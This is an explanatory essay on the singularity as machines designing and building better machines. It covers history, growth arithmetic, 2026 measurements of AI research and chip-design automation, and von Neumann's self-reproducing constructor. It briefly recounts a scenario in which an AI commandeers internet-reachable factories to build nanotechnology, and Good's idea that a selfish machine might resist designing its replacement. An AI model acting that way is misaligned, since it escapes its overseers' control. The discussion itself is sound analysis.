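# The Technological Singularity as Machines Designing and Building Better Machines

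## What does it mean for machines to design and build better machines?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology begins to improve so fast that human affairs can no longer go on as before. Writers disagree about what would trigger it. On one account, it begins when machines make better machines without human help. Existing machines design and build a successor, which then does the same job better. One full round of this loop is a generation. Many writers expect generations to get shorter, since a better machine should also design faster, and most discussion of runaway growth starts from that expectation.

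The account has two parts, either of which can exist without the other. Automated design means working out a design for a better machine, whether hardware or software, without human help. Automated production means making the designed machine, from materials to a working copy, also without human help.

The definition needs both designing and building, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a computer can, in one day, design another computer twice as fast as itself, but people in a factory need a year to build it. The first round takes a year and a day, and the second takes a year and half a day. By the eleventh round, the design work takes about 84 seconds, but the round still takes a year. The computers keep getting better, but only at the pace of the factory. Now suppose a robot workshop can build a complete copy of itself in a year but cannot change the plans. After ten years there are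 1,024 workshops, and the newest is no better than the first because only a human engineer can improve the design.

Formal models also include manufacturing delays. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) limits the computing power available to a self-improving AI according to how fast the hardware industry can fabricate and deploy new equipment.

Software makes it a little less clear what counts as building a machine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several loops through which AI could help to make better AI. Some involve hardware, such as new tools for making chips faster or better chip designs for existing factories. Others involve only software, such as a more efficient training process for the next model or changes that a model makes to its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) makes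 a similar division into algorithm, software implementation and hardware. Producing a software successor means running a training process, or just copying some files, on existing chips. A software loop can therefore continue for a while without a factory, but once the supply of hardware becomes the limit, further progress depends on factories.

Ord calls all of this recursive self-improvement, using the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off. The two-part definition covers only the extreme end of that range, where humans do none of the designing or building.

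### From Butler to Vinge

The ideas of machines designing better machines and machines building them have separate histories. In 1847 R. Thornton, the editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, worried about what a new mechanical calculator would do to schoolchildren, and wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) opens with this remark. It describes an early form of automated design, but Thornton doesn't say who would carry out the plan.

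Samuel Butler focused on how machines are produced. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing far faster than animals or plants, and proposes them as humanity's successors. Butler thought the machines of 1863 lacked a way to reproduce. Machinery was already "employed in begetting machinery", but machines would depend on people for the survival of their kind until they had "reproductive organs" of their own. Butler wavered over whether that would ever change. The letter says the births of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later it says the organs may develop after all, because people have an interest in developing them.

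Throughout the letter, however, humans make all the improvements. Usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and humans add daily to the machines' "beauty and delicacy". So Butler could just about imagine machines that build machines, but his letter doesn't include machines that design better ones.

The word "singularity" has a different origin again. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point, human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death, and it contains no machines that design or build anything, even though von Neumann had been working on a theory of self-reproducing machines.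 (In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it settles towards no value at all, not even infinity. Whether either man meant the phrase that exactly, nobody can now tell.)

The statistician I. J. Good developed the classic form of the design half over several years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. The first was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, one could then probably build a machine with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. One would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask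 it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting bigger. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

In a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

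Every step of that argument is about design, and so is the abstract's claim that "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines." Where the abstract mentions construction, the builder is human. Good writes that probably "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", which seems to refer to the first ultraintelligent machine. For the later machines, he names a designer but no builder. Since an invention is a design, the last invention could still leave a great deal of work for people in factories.

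Good did consider production. In the 1959 text, people no longer need to work once the explosion has happened, and in the 1962 text, the main machines have designed robots efficient enough to cause unemployment. Good seems to have expected automated production to be a result of the explosion. The two-part definition makes it a condition, so the runaway has not begun while people still run the factories, as it could have on Good's version.

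Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with Ulam's term, "singularity". In a 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, Vinge compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, argued more fully that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

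Vinge, though, treated machines designing better machines as a consequence of superhuman intelligence, and wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He gave four routes to it: a superhuman computer, a network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last route does not require a machine to have designed anything. Vinge also considered that the Singularity might not happen, because hardware progress might level off through "our inability to automate the design work" that further progress requires. Even for hardware, the obstacle he described was design, and he did not raise manufacturing as a separate problem.

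### How standard is the two-part definition?

Defining the singularity as machines both designing and building better machines is not very standard. The design part arguably is, since nearly everyone who writes about an intelligence explosion starts from I. J. Good, but fewer authors include both parts.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the clearest description of machines designing and building better machines in *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted that machines would come to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Reproduction here means building machines, self-improvement means designing better ones, and "without help" means that people do neither. Moravec wrote that human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. In that passage, he calls this a "genetic takeover" rather than a singularity.

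An old entry on the intelligence explosion in the LessWrong Wiki, an online forum's reference work, also includes manufacturing in the self-improvement loop. It describes a possible scenario, not offered as a definition, in which an AI uses manufacturing equipment it can reach through the internet to build nanotechnology, and turns a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer. The entry counts this as the AI's second act of self-improvement, possible only because of the first.

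Danaylov's collection is a fair test of which definitions of the singularity are standard. None of its sixteen definitions (a seventeenth entry invites readers to supply their own) requires machines to manufacture machines. The closest is from the futurist John Smart, who says technology might become "fully autonomous in its self-development", but this is only one of three possibilities he allows. The other two are that technology surpasses humans in mental complexity or improves so fast that the change looks instantaneous.

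Sceptics also leave out production. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes the ambition as a system that sustains its own improvement without human intervention, "drawing only on computing resources, power, and access to data", so someone else has to supply the computers. Klainerman, a mathematician, then compares the project with the attempt to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which has defeated biologists for some seventy years. They can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison is good, but it proves less about AI than Klainerman wants, because a living cell builds its successor out of raw materials, while an AI that receives its data centres ready-made does not have to solve that part of the problem. The analogy therefore applies most strongly to automated production,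 which Klainerman's description takes for granted.

The two-part definition is therefore best regarded as a strict version of Good's idea, with Moravec's second half made explicit. Comparing it with rival definitions helps show what it commits anyone to. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found that the term had picked up "an unfortunately large number of meanings" and sorted them into nine.

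| Sandberg's meaning | In short | Does it follow from the two-part definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No; the gains could shrink from round to round |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Nearly, provided that better machines also work faster |
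| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Only if the gains are large and concern intelligence |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans appears | No |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes afterwards | No |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Arguably, since people drop out of the loop |
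| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in instability and crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | No |

The second and third rows cover closely related ideas. Self-improving technology is looser than the two-part definition because people may take part. A machinist who uses a good lathe to make a better one qualifies. The intelligence explosion is narrower in that it concerns only intelligence, while the two-part definition accepts any kind of better machine. It is also looser, because it doesn't require machines to run the factory.

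Some of the other meanings are in tension. Danaylov reports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, extrapolates present trends to dates well past the arrival of superhuman AI, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that nobody can see past it. The two-part definition is neutral on this disagreement. It allows for machines that make better machines at a pace economists could chart.

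Sandberg also separates fast versions from slow ones by whether the change happens at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Production matters here because, as long as each generation includes new hardware, the loop can go no faster than machines can make that hardware.

The last row of the table, infinite progress, is the only one that is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg adds that "few, if any" consider it plausible.

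### Generations, exponentials and asymptotes

Suppose computing speed starts at 1. (Growth models usually write such a quantity as *A*, for capability, and *A* can also stand for efficiency or some measure of intelligence.) Here are three ways the speed might change over ten generations.

| Generations completed | Every round takes 2 years and doubles speed | Every round takes 2 years, and speed multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8... | Every round doubles speed, and takes half as long as the one before |
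|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 2: speed 2 | Year 2: speed 2 | Year 2: speed 2 |
| 2 | Year 4: speed 4 | Year 4: speed 8 | Year 3: speed 4 |
| 5 | Year 10: speed 32 | Year 10: speed 32,768 | Year 3.875: speed 32 |
| 10 | Year 20: speed 1,024 | Year 20: speed about 36 quadrillion | Year 3.996: speed 1,024 |

The first schedule is exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. The numbers become as large as anyone likes, but only for someone prepared to wait. Pick any date, however distant, and the speed on that date is finite. (Vinge's phrase for the singularity was "an exponential runaway". Taken at its word, that is a runaway with no infinity in it.)

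In the second schedule, the gains grow from round to round. This is super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, even one that starts far ahead. In the tenth round speed doubles ten times, so the doubling time, the time speed takes to double, has fallen to about 2.4 months. The generation time, the length of one round, is still two years. Only a finite number of two-year rounds fit before any date, so the speed on that date is again finite.

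Ord takes the third schedule from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985. Speed doubles every round, as in the first schedule, but the first round lasts two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches four years but never reaches it. After twenty rounds, the speed has passed a million times its starting value and the date is about two minutes short of year four. The speed passes every finite level before year four. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply alongside a vertical line at year four and never crosses it. That line is a vertical asymptote, and a date of this kind is called a finite-time singularity.

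Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. A strong singularity implies a weak one, since a quantity that passes every finite level must pass the human level. The converse is false, because machines that improved by the same small amount each year would eventually exceed human intelligence but would not reach infinite intelligence in a finite time.

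Popular writers mostly mean the weak kind. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" all as names for machines surpassing human intelligence. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids the disagreement over how to measure intelligence and where the human level lies. If the quantity passes every level, that disagreement stops mattering. Kendiukhov accepts that no real machine can meet this definition. The infinity marks the date by which some change of regime must come.

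Kendiukhov also reads the strong definition back into Good's 1965 passage, but this reading is strained because Good's wording doesn't require an asymptote. Leaving human intelligence "far behind" takes only a large, finite gap, and Good had already explained in a note to the 1962 essay that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

The two-part definition guarantees neither kind. Suppose the first new generation of machines adds half of the original machine's capability, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Each generation designs and builds a better one without people, forever, but none reaches twice the original machine's capability. Machines that could run the whole loop alone would presumably match human engineers at engineering, but they need not surpass humans at anything else. A weak singularity doesn't guarantee the two-part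 kind either, because a machine could be cleverer than every living human and still need people to build its successor.

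## How much of machine design do machines do now?

By late 2026, machines did a large share of the design work on their successors, but no machine designed one without human help. AI systems wrote most of the code at some leading labs and redesigned circuits in commercial chips. People still chose what to work on and decided whether the result was good enough to use.

### AI research, step by step

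A new AI model comes out of a long series of experiments. Somebody picks a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would make the model better at mathematics, then designs an experiment to answer it, writes the code, runs it on many chips and judges the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a September 2026 report by OpenAI, divides it into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings.

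OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published in November, examines how far coding agents speed up the company's own research. (An agent is an AI model that can run programs and work through many steps towards a goal.) The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. Of the tasks researchers gave to agents that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

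The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all AI research, and people presumably delegate what they expect an agent to manage. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If researchers learn what agents are good at, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to measure all of its research instead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part on a scale from no involvement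 to full autonomy.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. It did none of the work fully autonomously, and this is the figure most relevant to the two-part definition. The other figures call for some caution because the grader was also Claude.

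Both companies' totals hide large differences between the steps.

Machines have got furthest with running experiments. A large training run can fail in many ways, so somebody has to watch it. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of such monitoring tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents can also fix failures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally need two or three days. At OpenAI, some teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance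 fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks this estimate was also somewhat high.

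In a narrower test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In this test a machine improves the process that makes machines, but on a very small scale and toward a goal set by Anthropic.

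Agents do much worse on some other kinds of code. EconoTimes reports that they succeed unaided 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. So within the step called "writing code", machines far outperform people at some tasks and usually fail at others.

Agents can also design experiments, at least once someone has set the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. A score of zero matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings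 with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-size models.

The evidence on judgement is more mixed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. On the 92 test pairs, human agreement was an estimated 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

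That is compatible with the agents' success in the supervision project because the two tasks differ. In the supervision project, the problem was set in advance, and the agents could learn from experimental results when a hypothesis was wrong. A research proposal comes with no results, and *TASTE* scores a model by whether its judgments match those of experienced people, who may be mistaken.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement in the middle of a project, using 129 moments in real research sessions when the human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the human's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Since Anthropic selected moments where the human choice was poor,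 these results are evidence that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

People have kept more control over choosing the research question than over any other step. Very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026 was high-level planning. The company's staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In November interviews described by The Rundown AI, staff complained about agents' research judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. There are signs of change, however. Staff said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would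 last.

### What would count as a good measurement?

Most of these figures measure activity. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used $23,000 a day. These figures don't show how much research the machines did, because an agent can run all night and produce nothing of value.

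Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, don't settle the matter either. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as generating and ranking ideas. A tool that scores highly may also fail to speed up a real team, whose members have to fit it into the rest of their work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to be used together, because no single one tracks automation well. Companies could run randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, or record how researchers spend their time. They could also publish the number of researchers they employ, how they allocate their computing power, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of wages.

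Some of these would bear directly on automated design. If machines did all of it, researchers would spend no time on it and the research budget would include no wages, so a company could track how close both numbers are to zero. OpenAI has at least begun to do this in its November report, which has sections on where researchers spend their time and on agent use relative to labour costs. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, which suggests that they still want to keep the other 60%.

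Chan and colleagues also want companies to check how often errors in AI-generated work escape human review. Output can grow much faster than anyone's ability to check it. OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both report measures of automation, and that neither has proposed a threshold at which those measures would trigger limits.

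### Chip design

Chip designers relied on automation long before AI researchers did. A design starts with the architecture, which sets the chip's units and how they connect. Engineers then describe the logic of each unit in a programming language for hardware. Layout turns that description into physical components with positions and wires. Verification checks that the design does what it should before anyone pays to manufacture it.

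| Step | What machines did by late 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulated the options | Chose what the chip was for and what it should contain |
| Logic | Translated the code into circuits alone; rewrote some units to be smaller or faster | Wrote or directed most of the code and approved the changes |
| Layout | Placed and wired most components alone | Set the targets, arranged some large blocks and fixed what failed |
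| Verification | Ran the tests and proved some properties alone | Decided what to test and when to stop |

Conventional software, with no machine learning, does much of the work in the middle column. The newer question is whether AI does it better, and the best-known dispute is about layout. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that positions a chip's large memory blocks. It learns by trying many arrangements and getting a score for each, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers reported that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

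In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaChip and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a form of random search from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng's team had skipped the training on earlier chips that AlphaChip depends on, and had used far less computing power. They added that Google had by then used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips.

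The dispute matters a lot to anyone choosing a layout tool, but less to the question of how much design is automated, because simulated annealing is also a program. Whichever method is best, a machine positions the blocks after people have decided which blocks to include.

Other AI systems work on the logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers checked the change and accepted it for a coming version. Conventional software used later in the process independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models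 by 23%, which cut their total training time by about 1%. Because Gemini models had proposed the changes, this was a small but complete loop in software, although people ran the project.

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to improve Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and processors from the chip company AMD. OpenAI also had its models design a small processor core from a specification, as a test of end-to-end design. The following details come from the Chinese news report *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (凤凰网, 2026). Work on Jalapeño started in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model that was already ageing. The models' changes to one multiplier made it about 15% smaller and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Over the whole chip, the changes shrank the standard components of the vector unit by about 13% and those of the matrix unit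 by about 10%. Tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements.

OpenAI's models improved key blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. They did this by rewriting the code that describes the processor's circuits, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports the claim that this work completed a year's development in less than five months. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time for Jalapeño.

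A chip company would pay a lot for these gains. But 14% is the best result for individual blocks, and the whole chip improves by less if its other blocks stay the same. In each case, people also decided what the chip was for before the models started work on the circuits.

### Decades of computers designing computers

In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor by hand. A leading AI chip now has about 200 billion, none of them drawn by hand. Computers have helped to design better computers for half a century, and some writers think this history is strong evidence against a sudden explosion.

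Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, used Intel as the example in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Intel has tens of thousands of people and an enormous number of computers, so the company as a whole is already more capable than any one person. It uses both to design better processors and better software for designing processors. The new processors run the new software, which helps design the next processors. This loop is close to the one I. J. Good described, and it helped sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But the doubling time stayed roughly constant, so the result was exponential growth and not an explosion.

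Tim Tyler instead concludes from similar facts, in the essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, that the explosion is already under way, because machines have taken over engineering one piece at a time. He sees no future date on which self-improvement begins. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that the ability to make better technology belongs to an economy of people and tools rather than to any single mind, so making one part of that economy much better leaves the other parts unchanged.

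I think of these as versions of one continuity argument: more automation should bring more of what automation has brought so far.

The argument does show that feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion, since Intel had feedback for decades and got steady growth. Anyone who concludes from OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% that a runaway has begun needs to explain why this step differs from earlier ones, such as the automation of layout.

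### The last tenth

The usual reply is that a loop behaves differently once no human step remains. People were part of Intel's loop throughout, so each new processor had to wait for them however fast the computers became. Good's argument was about a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including those that Intel's engineers still did themselves. On this view, Intel's record with a partly automated loop is weak evidence of how a fully automated one would behave.

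Suppose that designing a new machine takes 100 days of work, one step after another, and that machines can do 90 days' worth while people must do the other 10. Faster machines would shorten only the 90 days.

| Speed of the machines | Design time with the human tenth | Overall speed-up | Design time with no human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 1 | 100 days |
| 2 | 55 days | 1.8 | 50 days |
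| 10 | 19 days | 5.3 | 10 days |
| 100 | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 10.1 days | 9.9 | 2.4 hours |

The tenth of the work that people do still takes 10 days, so the whole design can never be done more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If people must do a fraction *f* of the original work at their original speed, the maximum speed-up is 1/*f*. Leaving them a twentieth of the work allows a speed-up of up to 20, leaving them a hundredth allows up to 100, and the limit disappears only if they do none of it.

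The loop closes if each design doubles the speed of the machines that work on the next one. If building takes no time and there is no human step, each design takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's schedule. The first five take 194 days in total, and the finite-time singularity falls on day 200. If the human tenth remains and stays the same length, the first five designs take 224 days and the first hundred take 1,180. The machines eventually double in speed about every ten days, which is exponential growth with no finite-time singularity.

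So the reply is right about the long run but less helpful about the near future. After five designs, when the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start, the two loops are only a month apart, so an observer could not easily tell from the early pace which kind was running. The cap could also vanish gradually. If the human share shrank from a tenth to a twentieth to a hundredth, the cap would rise in visible steps, much as Tyler's gradual picture suggests.

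The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of where AI research stood in 2026. If the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic had taken no time, and the rest had gone at its old pace, research would have sped up by a factor of about 1.35. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the actual speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, the maximum speed-up would be a factor of between about 11 and 100.

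The calculation treats the list of jobs as fixed, but the history of chip design gives a reason to doubt that. When software took over layout, engineers designed much bigger chips, which turned out to need far more verification. OpenAI expects something similar in AI research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If new human tasks keep appearing as old ones go, the human share may stay well above zero for a long time, and the continuity argument will continue to hold.

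On the other hand, a lab may not need a machine with good judgement to take people out of the loop. A person might spend ten days choosing the best of a hundred ideas, while a fast enough machine could try all hundred. This works only where each experiment takes few resources and its results are easy to score. Trying every idea also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI already counts as a limit on its research and which may matter more as the other bottlenecks ease.

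## Can machines build machines without people?

Machines can in principle build other machines without people. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, or even something more complicated than itself. But in late 2026, no group of machines could make its own successors from raw materials without human help. Even factories that needed very few people on the floor relied on supply chains run by people. Every advanced machine also needs chips, which are among the hardest things to make.

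### Von Neumann's constructor

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists several common arguments against self-copying machines. One is that everyday experience suggests a machine can only make things simpler than itself. An automated assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

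In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann avoided both problems with a three-part machine that works from a description, such as instructions on a tape. The constructor builds whatever a description specifies. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller runs the other two in the right order.

To reproduce, the machine needs a description of these three parts. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine now lacks only a description, so the controller has the copier duplicate the original, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. The new machine can do everything its parent could, including reproduce.

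The description doesn't have to include a description of itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor follows it, while the copier only duplicates it, much as a photocopier can copy a recipe without being able to cook. Similarly, a living cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA to pass on. Von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

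Later work showed that the machine doesn't need to start with a full description of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a design by J. W. Thatcher in which the machine holds a description of most of itself and infers the rest from the results of its actions.

Von Neumann first imagined a physical machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It would pick up a part, check whether its instruction tape listed that part, and either join it to the parts already in place or throw it back. He never finished the design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an estimate that such a machine might need hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts. Von Neumann then turned to a more abstract machine that he could analyse mathematically. It existed on a grid of cells, each of which changed state according to the states of its neighbours.

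Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full implementation of the grid version in 1995. The body of their machine takes up 6,329 cells, and the tape that describes it takes up 145,315, about 23 times as many. Stevens later returned to moving parts with a simulated self-copying constructor of 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 are memory. In both cases, the machinery that does the building is small compared with the instructions.

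Suppose somebody changes the description before the machine uses it. The constructor builds whatever the new description specifies, and the copier passes the new description on. If the change adds a second arm, the offspring has two arms, and so do all its descendants. A longer description can specify a machine with more parts than its parent, so a machine can build something more complicated than itself. But the change has to leave the constructor, copier and controller in working order, or the offspring can't reproduce.

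In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann argued that a machine's ability to build other machines depends on a threshold of complexity. Machines below the threshold can only make machines simpler than themselves, so eventually their descendants can't build anything. Machines above it can make others as complex as themselves and, given a suitable description, more complex ones. This requires a constructor general enough to build every part of itself and much else besides. Copying alone isn't enough, because a growing crystal copies its own pattern without becoming more complicated.

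The scheme doesn't show that the offspring will be better. Freitas and Gilbreath note that von Neumann barely addressed whether a line of machines can keep improving. His grid machines are so fragile that almost any random change breaks them. Evolution relies on random changes, but an engineer can work out a good change in advance, and so could an AI system that designs machines. Von Neumann's constructor models automated production, and automated design would supply it with better descriptions.

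### Bringsjord's objection

In a 2022 Mind Matters podcast, the logician Selmer Bringsjord called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility".

Bringsjord argues that a series of AI systems that begins with ordinary computers can never reach an intelligence far beyond our own. Ordinary computers all belong to one class, the Turing machines, and given enough time and memory they can all solve the same problems. Mathematicians have also defined hypothetical machines that could solve problems no Turing machine can, but in his view a Turing machine can never create one.

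The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replies that there is plenty of room for improvement within the same class. If human minds are Turing machines, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to one class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. The reply is even stronger for hardware. Intel's first microprocessor and a modern AI chip are in the same class if both have enough memory, yet the modern chip is far better. Machines could therefore keep making faster, cheaper and cleverer machines for a very long time without breaking Bringsjord's rule.

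Chalmers also doubts the rule. The mathematics covers a machine that works only with digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, a machine that can handle physical materials might build a device that uses one.

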